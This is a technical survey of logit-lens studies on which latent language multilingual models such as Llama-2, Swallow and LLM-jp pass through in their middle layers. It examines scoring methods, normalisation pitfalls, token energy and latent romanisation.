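A language identifier works best on real text of reasonable length. Middle layers often decode to fragments, names or nonsense, and an identifier that must choose among candidate languages will assign even these to one of them. With only a few tokens, the result may depend on a single ambiguous word. Running the identifier on random tokens from the model's vocabulary is a useful control. If it labels most of them English, a similar share of English in the early layers is very weak evidence that those layers resemble English.

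In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) analyze whole answers. At every position of the generated text, they take the top token from each layer, which gives one sequence of tokens per layer. They join these tokens into words, because many fragments occur in several languages, and run a language identifier on each word. The identifier compares the word's characters with typical character patterns for each language and returns probabilities, which they average over the sequence.

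However, neighbouring decoded tokens may not belong together, because the model continues from the answer it generated, not from the tokens that the lens decodes at an earlier layer. If a middle layer decodes to the beginning of an English word at one position and the end of a French word at the next, the method could join them into a word that exists in neither language. Using only the top token also ignores close alternatives, so a layer with English at 0.51 and French at 0.49 looks entirely English at that position.

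### Counting scripts and function words

A simpler approach is to group tokens by script. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) records the script of the top token at each layer and averages the results over logic puzzles. This requires no word list or known answer, and it works well for separating scripts such as Devanagari (used for Hindi) and Latin.

Treating Latin script as English is an error. The same paper makes it when linking its script counts to earlier claims that Llama models "think" in English. French, German, Indonesian and romanised Hindi also use Latin letters. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports readable fragments of romanised words in the last ten layers of the models it examines. A Latin-script token in the middle of a Hindi run could therefore be a romanised Hindi word.

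Plots of probability summed by script also need a reference line for each script's share of the vocabulary. Qian and Scherrer add up the probability of all tokens in a script. For translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the Latin-script total stays near 0.50 up to layer 15, although English function words, such as articles and prepositions, total only about 0.01 at layer 16. The most likely explanation is that Latin-script tokens make up about half of the vocabulary, so even a nearly uniform distribution gives them half of the probability. When the target is Russian, the Cyrillic total stays between 0.05 and 0.10 in the early and middle layers. The gap between the Latin and Cyrillic totals in those layers would reflect the makeup of the vocabulary rather than what the model is doing.

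Qian and Scherrer separate English from other languages in Latin script by counting function words that occur only in English. For closely related languages, they count characters that only one of the two uses, as ї is used in Ukrainian but not Russian. Both counts are precise but incomplete. "Flower" is not a function word, so a layer that decodes entirely to "flower" would score zero for English. Similarly, a low count of exclusive characters may not mean the language is absent, since many words contain none.

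### Words and characters that belong to two languages

No score can assign a language to a word that is spelled the same in both languages. Schut and colleagues deliberately included such words, and 14 of their 75 Dutch words are also on the English list, as are 15 or 16 of the French words. In the cloze results of Zhong and colleagues, the French–English model Lucie sometimes gave English answers a higher probability than French ones. They attribute this to English answers that are also valid French words, and list the overlap as a limitation of their dataset.

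Chinese and Japanese pose the same problem on a larger scale. 花, the standard example of a Chinese answer, is the same token in Japanese and also means "flower" there. When the prompt asks for Chinese, the last layer's "Chinese" label comes from the prompt rather than the token. Reporting only English versus non-English, as *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* does, is safer but can't show whether a Japanese model uses Japanese or Chinese.

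Dropping ambiguous words, as Zhong and colleagues do for Chinese and Japanese, separates the languages but makes the sample less typical. Keeping them as a separate category, such as "English or French", would be accurate but would make the plot less tidy by adding a line.

### The list of candidates and what normalisation hides

First-token scores needn't add up to one. Wendler and colleagues note that they usually add up to less, because most of the vocabulary belongs to none of the expected words. (With shared prefixes they could add up to more.) Bayazit and colleagues plot the raw scores, but for some statistics they divide each score by the sum over all candidate languages:

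$$q(\ell) = \frac{s(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} s(\ell')}$$

Dividing each language's score by the total gives the proper distribution needed to calculate how spread out the languages are or how often a language other than the expected one comes first. However, it discards the total itself. Suppose that START("flower") has eight tokens, START(花) has two, and an early layer spreads its probability evenly over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. English then scores 0.00025 and Chinese about 0.00006. After normalisation, English has 80 percent, only because it has four times as many tokens as Chinese. The layer contains no information about flowers, and the two candidates together hold only 0.03 percent of the probability.

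The choice of candidate languages also changes the result. In the invented middle layer above, English has a 75 percent share if the candidates are English and Chinese. Japanese, whose word for "flower" is also 花, gets the same 0.18 score as Chinese, so adding it lowers the English share to 60 percent even though the hidden state hasn't changed. Leaving a language out matters just as much, because a study that scores only English and Chinese can't detect a Japanese pivot.

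In experiments with ordinary sentences, Bayazit and colleagues found that the leading language generally had a smaller share with 21 candidate languages than with 9, and that a language other than the prompt's came first more often. Some of this would happen by chance. If the scores were pure noise, another language would come first in 8 out of 9 cases with 9 candidates and in 20 out of 21 with 21. How often this happens can therefore only be compared between studies that use the same list of languages.

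A normalised plot should come with the total probability of all candidates and the entropy of the full token distribution. If the total is tiny, the shares at that layer should not be interpreted. It also helps to fix the candidates before looking at the results, and to include the source language, the target language, English, and any other language prominent in the training data.

The scores suit different kinds of prompt, and each has an error that one should check for:

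| Score | Suitable use | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| First-token score | One known answer per language, with different beginnings | Short prefixes and bytes bring in unrelated words |
| Product over the whole word | Known answers with several tokens or a shared first character | Penalises words with many tokens; later factors depend on the candidate's own beginning |
| Sum over synonyms | Translation or cloze prompts with several correct answers | Longer or looser synonym lists raise a language's score |
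| Sum over synonyms with a threshold | Finding strong signals among many languages | Removes weak signals spread over several languages |
| Identifier on short continuations | Ordinary text without a known answer | Assigns a language to noise and ambiguous fragments |
| Identifier on reconstructed words | Complete generated answers | Joins tokens that don't belong together; ignores close runners-up |
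| Script of the tokens | Target languages with their own script | Mistakes other Latin-script text for English; reflects the make-up of the vocabulary |
| English-only function words | Separating English from other Latin-script languages in running text | Misses English content words |
| Characters exclusive to one language | Closely related languages | Misses words that contain no such character |

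## What the layers of an English-dominated model show

As far as Wendler and colleagues knew, they were the first to use a model's hidden states to test whether it passes through English. They ran all three sizes of Llama-2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively. To save memory, they used 8-bit quantization, which stores most weights in one byte instead of the usual two. The rounding shifts probabilities a little but is unlikely to create differences as large as those they report.

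The results for Chinese come from 353 translation prompts, 139 repetition prompts and 139 cloze prompts. The main plots show the average probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer.

### From noise to English to Chinese

When the largest model translates into Chinese, neither the English word nor the Chinese word has any noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The entropy is about 14 bits out of a possible 15, so no other token stands out either. Around layer 41, the entropy falls to between 1 and 2 bits, equivalent to two to four equally likely tokens, and the probability of the English word rises sharply. The English word stays more likely until about layer 70, while the probability of the Chinese word grows slowly. The Chinese word then overtakes the English one, and its probability climbs steeply in the last five layers.

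The same pattern appears in the cloze task and in the two smaller models. When the answer is in German, French or Russian, English also appears first, in the middle layers.

The layer numbers are approximate. Wendler and colleagues assign layers 71 to 80 to Chinese, but Robert West, the senior author, says in the ETH Board's news article on the study, *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, that Chinese is more likely than English only in the last four to five layers. If the final rise in the probability of Chinese takes about five layers in every model, it takes up 16 percent of the smallest model and 6 percent of the largest, so plotting the models by relative depth would misalign them at this stage.

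A larger rerun by Bayazit and colleagues, also at EPFL, supports the basic finding. It used 16,146 translation prompts built from nine languages, none of them English. The smallest Llama-2 model again gave English words relatively high probability in its intermediate layers before answering in other languages.

### What an average over prompts can hide

Suppose the English and Chinese curves are both at 0.5 at some layer. Each word may have a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, or the English word may have a probability of 1 on half the prompts and the Chinese word a probability of 1 on the other half. The curves look the same in both cases, but in the second case no single hidden state mixes the two languages.

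The error bars can't distinguish these two cases, because they describe the uncertainty of the mean and not the spread between prompts. If 353 prompts were split evenly between 0 and 1, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.55, even though no prompt would have a value near that range. The entropy can distinguish them, since it would average 1 bit in the first case and zero in the second.

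A smooth crossover can mislead in the same way. If every prompt switched abruptly from English to Chinese, but at different layers between 70 and 80, the average would still change gradually. In the Llama-2 plots, the entropy rises slightly as probability moves from English to Chinese. Abrupt switches between two near-certain words would leave the entropy flat, so some prompts probably do pass through a mixed state. The slow growth of Chinese before the crossover is harder to interpret because it could come from a minority of prompts that never favour English. Plotting the share of prompts in which English leads, or a sample of individual curves, would show whether such prompts exist.

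Wendler and colleagues plotted individual prompts for translation from German into Chinese with the largest model. They used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a flat map so that the distances between them match a given set of distances as closely as possible. They defined the distance between a hidden state and a token as the negative logarithm of the token's probability under the lens. English and Chinese tokens formed separate clusters, and the paths from layer to layer went through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. This makes it less likely that the averages mix two very different groups of prompts. However, the map relies on the lens's own probabilities, so it isn't independent evidence.

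Plotting only two words also leaves out every other token. If the probabilities of the English and Chinese words add up to 0.6 at a layer with an entropy of 1.5 bits, the remaining 0.4 must belong to a handful of tokens, and the analyst should look them up. They may be synonyms, words in a third language, or related words that translate nothing in the prompt. *Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case of the last kind in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When OLMo translates "bronchitis" into Chinese, the token with the highest probability in any layer is the one for "lung", which a plot of "bronchitis" and its Chinese translation would miss.

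### Token energy

Wendler and colleagues defined token energy to estimate how much of a hidden state the lens leaves out. In Llama-2, the rows of the unembedding matrix span all the dimensions of the hidden state, so no direction is completely invisible to the lens. But the rows cover some directions much more than others. In the largest model, a quarter of the principal components (the directions in which the rows vary most) account for half of the variance.

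If $u_t$ is the row for token *t* and *v* is the number of tokens, the token energy *E* of a hidden state *h* is given by

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h,\,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s,\,u_t)}$$

The numerator measures how closely the state lines up with the token rows on average, whether it points towards or away from them. The denominator measures how closely the token rows line up with one another on average. A state with an energy of 1 lines up with the token rows as closely as a typical token row does.

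An invented model with three dimensions and two tokens shows the effect. The tokens' rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the denominator is 0.5. A state of (1, 0, 0) has an energy of 1. A state of (0.2, 0, 0.98) has almost the same length, but most of it lies in the third dimension, where neither token has any weight, so its energy is only 0.2. The lens ranks the first token highest in both cases, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the state the lens leaves out.

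In the largest Llama-2, the energy stays at around 20 percent until about layer 70, then rises to 30 percent just as Chinese overtakes English. Wendler and colleagues use these values to argue that much of the middle-layer state hardly affects the next-token scores.

The level of 20 percent is hard to interpret because the formula compares the state with a typical token row, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the vector matters for the output. The energy is only 30 percent even after the last layer, when no later layers could use the rest of the state, so a low value alone can't prove that a state carries information for later processing. The increase near the end is better evidence because it shows that the last layers turn the state towards the token rows.

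Knowing the energy of a random vector would also help in interpreting the 20 percent figure. If the token rows pointed evenly in all directions, that energy would be close to 1, and 20 percent would be strikingly low. But it would be much lower if the rows have a strong direction in common, and 20 percent might then be nothing unusual. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found signs of such a direction. In all three sizes of Llama-2, one direction of the unembedding matrix far outweighs the others, and a token's position along it largely reflects how frequent the token is.

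Averaging over 32,000 tokens makes the energy insensitive to any one of them. If a state has a cosine of 0.5 to the row for "flower", that row adds only 0.25/32,000 to the numerator. This may be why the energy hardly changes around layer 41, where the entropy drops by 12 bits or more and the English word appears.

The model uses some of the directions that the lens misses. Cancedda removed from the 13-billion-parameter model's hidden states the 5 percent of directions that affect the logits least. The model's predictions on English text became much worse, especially when the directions were removed in the early layers. The main reason was a mechanism called an attention sink. Each attention head has to distribute a fixed amount of attention over the tokens so far, and a head with nothing useful to attend to puts most of it on the first token. The model marks that token with a large vector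 that lies almost entirely in these low-effect directions.

Cancedda then swapped the low-effect parts of the hidden states between texts, which left the first token's state unchanged because that token is the same in every text. After the swap, the last 5 percent of directions no longer made a special difference. So Llama-2 relies on directions that the lens tends to miss, but mainly to manage attention. The experiment gives no evidence that the state at the end of a translation prompt stores a concept in those directions.

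### A concept space or a translation into English

The simplest interpretation of the curves is that Llama-2 really does translate into English and back. Wendler and colleagues prefer the concept account, in which a middle-layer state represents a meaning and English tokens merely lie closest to it. They call the region of such states a concept space and assign a role to each of the three phases:

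| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading answer | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither | Joins word fragments and builds up the meaning of the input |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English | Represents the answer as a concept |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese | Expresses the concept in the target language |

In this account, English is a pivot for meaning but not for vocabulary, because the model never produces an English word and then translates it.

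A small bias could plausibly produce such a large lead for English. After normalisation, and leaving the gain aside, a hidden state in the largest model has a length of √8192, or about 90.5. The token rows have an average length of 1.52. A logit is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If the cosine is 0.20 for "flower" and 0.15 for 花, a difference of about three degrees, then the logit for "flower" is almost 7 points higher, which makes "flower" about 970 times as probable.

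The main evidence for the concept account is that token energy stays flat through the whole English phase and rises only later, with the Chinese word. If layer 60 held a finished English answer, one might expect the energy to rise with the English word too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a state that combined an English word with a lot of context would also have low token energy.

The cloze results rule out one version of the translation account, in which the middle layers only represent an English translation of the input word. Translation prompts can't rule this out, because "flower" is the English for both the input word and the answer. A cloze prompt describes a flower without naming it, so when the lens decodes "flower" there, the model must already have worked out the answer, though it could still have done so in English.

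The two accounts also make different predictions for other languages. If the model moves from an English word to a Chinese word, there is no reason for the Russian or Hindi word to become more likely along the way. If the state represents a concept, correct words in every language should become somewhat more likely. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how translation develops during multilingual training, reports this second pattern. Candidate words in languages other than the target become modestly more likely. The increase is largest for English, followed by languages that share the target's script, then the rest.

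The Llama-2 results don't necessarily contradict this, even though the input language stays at zero throughout, because they are plotted as probabilities, while the newer study uses log-probabilities. A word whose logit is 7 points below that of "flower" has less than a thousandth of its probability, so it would look like zero on a probability plot even if it ranked far above unrelated words. A test for a concept space therefore needs log-probability plots as well.

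The map of individual paths fits the concept account less well. Wendler and colleagues take the English cluster to mean that a middle-layer state gives high probability to English words in general, not only the correct one. The concept of a flower gives no reason to favour the English words for "snow" or "mountain". The frequency direction in the unembedding matrix might explain this. A state that points along it would raise the probability of common tokens, and in a model like Llama-2 most of these are probably English. That would make English look stronger without any English reasoning, although it wouldn't explain why "flower" ranks first among English words. Comparing English and Chinese words of similar frequency could test this.

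The accounts differ partly in wording, as *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) illustrates. It applied a language identifier to the ten most probable tokens at each layer while Llama-2 answered factual questions in Chinese. English dominated the middle and upper layers, which the paper first describes as an English-centred concept space. It then notes that the mix of languages in those layers hardly depends on the language of the question, and concludes that multilingual models "think" in a concept space of their own. Distinguishing the accounts further requires changing the hidden states and observing the output, as *Separating Tongue from Thought* does with the smallest Llama-2.

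### Estonian and a model from another family

Each language in the main experiments has billions of tokens in Llama-2's training text, many vocabulary tokens of its own, or both. Wendler and colleagues also tested the smallest model on 99 words in Estonian, which has neither. In translation, English again appeared in the middle layers and Estonian only in the final ones. The model answered correctly much less often than for the other languages, so the Estonian curve ends lower.

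Every final answer on the cloze task was wrong, but the correct Estonian word had a probability slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the lens decodes to English. The model may sometimes have identified the right concept and then failed to put it into Estonian, but probabilities this small are weak evidence for that.

Wendler and colleagues also repeated the three Chinese tasks with Mistral-7B, a model from Mistral AI, and got results consistent with Llama-2. They take this as a sign that the findings are universal, which seems too strong a conclusion from one additional model of similar size and architecture. The results do show that the pattern isn't peculiar to the way Meta trained Llama-2.

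### Why copied Chinese words behave differently

When Llama-2 repeats a German, French or Russian word, the probability of English still rises before that of the correct word, though less clearly than in translation. The one clear exception in the main experiments is repeating a Chinese word, where the probability of Chinese rises together with that of English or even faster.

It is odd that English appears at all in a copying task. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model has to understand the prompt to recognise the task as copying, and that this understanding takes place in the concept space. They attribute the Chinese exception to the Chinese words all having their own tokens.

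Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese answers in the translation and cloze tasks are also single tokens, yet English clearly comes first in those tasks. A word having its own token must therefore matter mainly when the model can copy that word from the prompt. Even this doesn't explain Estonian, which also overtook English early in the repetition task, although its words don't have their own tokens.

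The French and German word lists would allow a more direct test, because about half of the words on each are single tokens. If tokenization causes the effect, single-token words should show less English than multi-token words in the same language. This comparison would keep the language and its share of the training text constant, unlike a comparison of Chinese with Russian.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) suggests another explanation. It distinguishes attention heads that copy a text token by token from heads that copy its meaning. When the researchers switched off token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated word for word. When given a vocabulary list to repeat, Llama-2-7B wrote sentences using the words on it.

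If the repetition task uses both routes, the lens would show the target language early whenever the token route dominates. That route could dominate for a Chinese character because copying it takes a single step, and for an Estonian word because the model has learned too little Estonian for the meaning route to contribute much. French and German words would activate the meaning route more strongly and bring English with it. This conjecture would explain both exceptions. The same paper found that the two routes are harder to tell apart for single-token words, where token-copying heads may also carry some meaning. To test the conjecture, researchers could switch off each group of heads in turn and repeat the lens reading on the Chinese and Estonian prompts.

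## How the reading changes with training data and script

Llama-2's training text was almost 90 percent English, so the English in its middle layers may simply reflect that share. One way to test this is to take the same readings from models trained on a different mix of languages. In their 2024 preprint, Zhong and colleagues did this with Llama-2, Swallow (Llama-2 further trained mainly on Japanese) and LLM-jp (trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese). All three models had 13 billion parameters and 40 layers.

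In the version published in 2025, Zhong and colleagues replaced LLM-jp with the newer LLM-jp-3 and added two models each for Chinese, French and Arabic. Both versions score whole words from the same 166-word list.

### Japanese answers

When the answer was Japanese, the logit lens showed mainly English in Llama-2's middle layers in translation, repetition and cloze tasks. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to both Japanese and English. In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese dominated in the repetition and cloze tasks, and English was almost absent.

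The 2025 version extends the cloze test to the other languages, testing each model in the language its developers added. In the further-trained models, that language appears in early layers, but most of these models still rely mainly on English. The balanced models mostly favour the added language from the early layers onward. The Arabic results are the least certain because GPT-4 translated the words and Zhong and colleagues could not fully check the translations.

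These results show that some models don't need English to answer in another language. But LLM-jp's prompt and answer were both Japanese, so its curves would look the same whether it used Japanese as a pivot or worked directly in the requested language.

### Translating between French and Chinese

Translation between French and Chinese is a better test, since a Japanese reading can't come from the input or the output. Llama-2's intermediate layers again decoded to English, with Japanese close to zero. Swallow gave noticeable probability to both English and Japanese, but more to English. In LLM-jp, Japanese was considerably more likely than English when the target was Chinese, but English was more likely when the target was French. For example, when LLM-jp-3 translates "préparation" into Chinese, its middle layers decode to Japanese 準備 instead of "prepar".

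This is good evidence that a pivot, as the lens measures it, doesn't have to be English. The word list excludes words that Japanese and simplified Chinese spell the same way, but 準備 is also the traditional Chinese spelling, so some of the probability counted as Japanese could be traditional Chinese. That seems unlikely to explain the whole effect in a model trained so heavily on Japanese. Repeating the analysis with words like 音楽 ("music") would settle the question, because both Chinese spellings, 音乐 and 音樂, differ from the Japanese one.

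Zhong and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a model favours whichever latent language is closer to the target. They noted one exception in Swallow, where Japanese was more likely during translation from Chinese into French than from French into Chinese. They suggested that Swallow's training text might contain French–Chinese word pairs, but said this would be hard to verify.

The 2025 results suggest a simpler explanation for the exceptional case. This time Zhong and colleagues combined four source languages with four target languages. A source closer to Japanese raised the probability of Japanese in the earlier middle layers, and a target closer to Japanese raised it in the later ones. In that case the source was Chinese and the target was French, so the source's effect may have outweighed the target's.

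In the balanced models, one latent language can replace another partway through the layers. The language closer to the source rises in probability first, then the one closer to the target, and finally the target. Zhong and colleagues call this a "Probabilistic Cascade" and also found it in Baichuan2, a model trained mainly on English and Chinese. The French models fit less well. Claire-Mistral gave French little probability in its middle layers in any setting, even though its further training was entirely in French.

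In the 2024 preprint, Zhong and colleagues also examine how Swallow's hidden states shift from English to Japanese. They took 30 word pairs with a single token in each language and subtracted the hidden state after layer 26 from the one after layer 40. Adding the average difference to a layer-26 state changed its top tokens from English to Japanese. Most of the change was in a few of the 5,120 dimensions, and they interpret those few as dimensions for language identity. But the average also includes anything the last 14 layers add regardless of language. Comparing it with the same average for English answers would show which dimensions depend on the language.

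### When a middle layer gives another country's answer

Zhong and colleagues asked the three models, in Japanese, which month the new school term starts in Japan. The answer is April. Llama-2's middle layers favoured "September" or "nine", the usual American answer, and the correct answer appeared only in later layers. In Swallow, 九 ("nine") appeared once, at layer 36. In LLM-jp, 九 did not appear, although other wrong numbers appeared in the early layers.

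"Nine" isn't an English translation of the correct answer, which suggests that the middle layers can hold different content, not just the same content in another language. However, this is a single question with a number as its answer, and "nine" might come up for other reasons. Asking about countries where the term starts in other months would show whether Llama-2 defaults to the American answer.

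In 2025 Zhong and colleagues followed this up with 49 questions about "our country", such as its highest mountain or official language. They first asked each model every question in English about the United States and in Japanese about Japan, and kept both answers as references. They then asked the questions in Japanese without naming a country and tracked the probability of each reference answer. Llama-2 favoured the American answer through most of the middle layers, while Swallow and LLM-jp-3 favoured the Japanese one from earlier layers. When the question was in English, all three favoured the American answer. Llama-2's final answer could also be wrong, as when it was asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country" and answered 英語 ("English").

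The design doesn't separate culture from language, because the American reference is always in English and the Japanese one is always in Japanese. If a middle layer decoded to "Mount Fuji" in English, it would count towards neither reference. Scoring each answer in both languages would fix this. The references are also the model's own answers, so they may be wrong.

### Aya-23

Trinley and colleagues compared Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. Only about 8 percent of Llama-3.1's training tokens were multilingual. Chinese-LLaMA-2 adapts Llama-2 to Chinese and adds 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary. The study covered 54 translation tasks and 13 languages: Chinese, Dutch, English, Estonian, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Aya-23 supports all of these except Estonian and Finnish.

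In English-to-Chinese translation, several languages, including Japanese, had noticeable probability in layers 20 to 27 of Aya-23, but English still dominated. Llama-3.1 showed mostly English until the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese dominated most layers.

Trinley and colleagues take the Japanese reading as a sign that Aya-23 uses related languages. But Chinese and Japanese belong to different language families. They mainly share characters and vocabulary, so the same token may have counted towards both languages.

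The paper compares the models across all 54 tasks using the area under each language's probability curve. It reports that Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama-3.1 in 8 of the 13 languages but names only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. Llama-3.1 doesn't officially support Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. If it often fails to produce the right Korean word, its area for Korean will be small whatever happens in the middle layers. Some of the difference may therefore reflect translation accuracy.

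The same problem affects their finding that the output language influences the readings more than the input language does. Using a language as the output made a significant difference for 12 of the 13 languages, while using it as the input did so for 7. If the areas cover every layer, they include the last ones, where the output language has to appear. A fairer test would include only the layers before the output language ranks first.

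In Aya-23, English still had significantly higher probabilities than the other languages. Cohere has not published the training mixture, so it is unclear how much English this "balanced" model was trained on.

The Chinese-LLaMA-2 result is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Zhong and colleagues that most further-trained models rely mainly on English. The ChineseLLaMA2 model they tested may be an exception, or the results may differ because of the task or the scoring. Trinley and colleagues added up synonyms in a translation task, and their model had 7 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

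### Qwen1.5 and newer models

In *Getting More from Less*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported finding no English in the intermediate layers of Qwen1.5, an Alibaba model family trained largely on English and Chinese. They state this in one sentence, with no plot or probabilities. They used versions with 1.8, 4 and 14 billion parameters elsewhere in the study but don't say which they examined with the lens. They also don't say what the layers decoded to instead, which could have been Chinese or nothing readable.

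The finding is therefore a good reason to test Qwen1.5 properly, but weak evidence that the model has no English pivot. In Mistral-7B, which the same study describes as English-centric, the logit lens did show English before the model answered in Chinese, Japanese or Russian.

In more recent work, Qian and Scherrer report that an English default comes before the target language in Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Part of their evidence comes from changing hidden states, so it isn't directly comparable with the Qwen1.5 result. The two Qwen models also differ in size and training. Still, the Qwen1.5 result can't be assumed to hold for the whole Qwen family.

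*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* reports logit lens readings for Qwen-3, a Swallow model and CAT-Thinking on science, mathematics and programming questions. On manual inspection, the readings for Qwen-3 and Swallow contained many Chinese tokens, while those for CAT-Thinking seemed to be mostly Japanese from the early layers onward. Bayazit and colleagues include Apertus and OLMo-2 in their comparison of probes.

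Readings from newer models can also depend on the text used to fit the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted one lens to Qwen3.5-9B on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. On 39 of 80 prompts, the most frequent script across layers was Latin with the English-fitted lens and Chinese with the Chinese-fitted lens. The plain logit lens isn't fitted on any text, so it avoids this problem.

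### Romanised words on the way to another script

Some of the Latin-script tokens the lens shows are pieces of romanised words in the target language. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) call this latent romanisation in *RomanLens*. For example, when Llama-2-7B translates French "porte" ("door") into Hindi, pieces of the romanised word "darwaza" appear intermittently between layers 20 and 29, before the Devanagari characters do.

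One study looked for romanised tokens in a model's hidden layers in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese. At each step of writing a word, it checked whether a matching romanised token had a probability above 0.1 in any of the last ten layers. The main results are for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, and there are further experiments on Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. Romanised tokens appeared in every language except Chinese.

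In most languages, the rate of romanised tokens in any one layer was at most about 1 percent for the first token of a word, but up to 20 percent for the last. Saji and colleagues suggest that the end of a word is easier to predict, so the model determines it before the layers that produce the native script. Most studies of latent language read only the first token, where romanisation is rare. Romanisation matters more when researchers decode every position in a longer text.

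Part of the increase could come from the matching rule. For the last token, the study counts any ending of the romanised word as a match. Many romanised Indian words end in "a", which is also one of the most common English words. Running the same check with romanised forms of unrelated words would show how many matches occur by chance.

Saji and colleagues attribute the absence of romanisation in Chinese to its writing system and the large amount of Chinese training text. Tokenization may also contribute, because a Chinese word often takes only one or two tokens, which leaves fewer late positions where a romanised form could appear.

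Romanisation doesn't replace the English phase. When Gemma-2-9B translated from French into Malayalam or Tamil, English appeared in the middle layers and lasted until the final few. The target language appeared from about layer 40 of 42 in native script, and one or two layers earlier when the prompt asked for a romanised answer.

*The Latin Substrate* reports the same effect in transliteration, where the model rewrites a word in another script without translating it. The study used Malayalam words and five target scripts (Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek and Telugu), so neither the input nor the output was in Latin script. Romanised fragments appeared in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B for all five scripts, more often than in the earlier translation, repetition and cloze tasks. The pattern also held for Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-2-13B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse.

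### Does the model need the romanised form?

Saji and colleagues tested how models handle script using activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. They took the states for a Hindi word from a prompt that translated it into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Malayalam into Italian. The effect on the answer was almost the same whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or in Latin letters. Gemma-2-9B therefore seems to encode a word's meaning similarly in both scripts. But the experiment varied the script of the input, so it doesn't show that the model must go through a romanised form to produce native-script output.

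*The Latin Substrate* describes experiments that change the output script. The researchers averaged hidden states over Hindi and Arabic sentences, separately for native script and Latin letters. They used the difference between the averages as a steering vector, a direction added to the hidden states at every layer. This switched the answer's script while largely preserving its meaning. Steering towards Latin also worked for most other non-Latin scripts tested. Steering away from Latin gave varied results, with Polish sometimes drifting towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai.

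They also found a few attention heads in late layers of Llama-3.1-8B that control the choice of script. When they copied the activity of five heads from native-script runs into runs on romanised Hindi at every step, all 70 answers changed to Devanagari. Copying it only at the first token changed 36 percent of the answers. In the other direction, from Devanagari to Latin, 77 percent changed with copying at every step and 4 percent with copying only at the first token. Switching off the top ten heads made 20 percent of native-script answers come out in Latin letters, but no Latin-script answers changed.

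This supports the paper's view that Latin script is a default in these models, but it doesn't establish that the romanised fragments help to produce the native-script word. Testing that would require removing the romanised component from the middle layers and seeing whether the answer gets worse. The paper treats its lens readings as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

### How romanised fragments pass for English

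In one example from Saji and colleagues, Llama-2-13B translates French "fleur" into romanised Malayalam, and the lens shows "push" and "poo". Both look like English words, but "push" is the beginning of "pushpam", a Malayalam word for "flower", and "poo" is another. Similarly, *The Latin Substrate* shows the fragment "bar" in the upper layers when Llama-2-13B writes "barish", the Hindi word for "rain", in Cyrillic.

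Script counts would misclassify all three, and a language identifier might too. The first-token score is safer because "push" and "poo" can't begin "flower". It can still fail when the two words start with the same letters, as English "name" and Hindi "naam" do.

For English loanwords, the lens can't distinguish an English pivot from a romanised word. One of the Hindi cloze prompts in *RomanLens* has the answer बॉल, the English word "ball" written in Devanagari. If the lens shows "ball", the same token could be either English or romanised Hindi.

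For languages with a non-Latin script, it helps to add the romanised word as a separate candidate and to exclude loanwords. Reading the next position can also help, since "push" followed by "pam" at the same layer is probably the Malayalam word "pushpam".

The tokenizer affects whether romanisation is visible. *The Latin Substrate* uses Llama-2-13B for its example plots because that model has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama-3 splits them into bytes, which makes the decoded output hard to read.

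### Which explanation fits best

Training share, tokenizer, language similarity and model size could all affect the latent language. Most comparisons between models change several of these at once:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Also changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 and Swallow | Size, architecture, starting weights | Vocabulary | Japanese appears alongside English |
| Swallow and LLM-jp | Size, number of layers | Vocabulary, amount of English, order of training | English leads in Swallow; LLM-jp varies with the target |
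| LLM-jp with a Chinese or French target | The whole model | Source language, script | Japanese leads for Chinese, English for French |
| Mistral-7B before and after translation training | Size, architecture, first-stage training | Accuracy | English becomes stronger |
| Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | Model family | Size | Romanised fragments in both |

Changing the target language in LLM-jp gives the cleanest comparison because the weights, tokenizer and training data all stay the same. It shows that the latent language isn't a fixed property of a model, so training share can't be the only cause. It doesn't show which kind of similarity matters, because French is close to English in both vocabulary and script, and Chinese shares both characters and many words with Japanese. Testing Korean and Vietnamese would help separate vocabulary from script, since both languages have many words of Chinese origin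 but aren't normally written in Chinese characters.

Training data has some effect on the reading. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further on translating questions from Swahili and Hindi into English. English then became stronger in the middle layers when the model answered in Chinese, Japanese or Russian, although none of these was in the new training data. The tokenizer probably didn't cause this, because the procedure adjusts an existing model and the paper mentions no change to its vocabulary.

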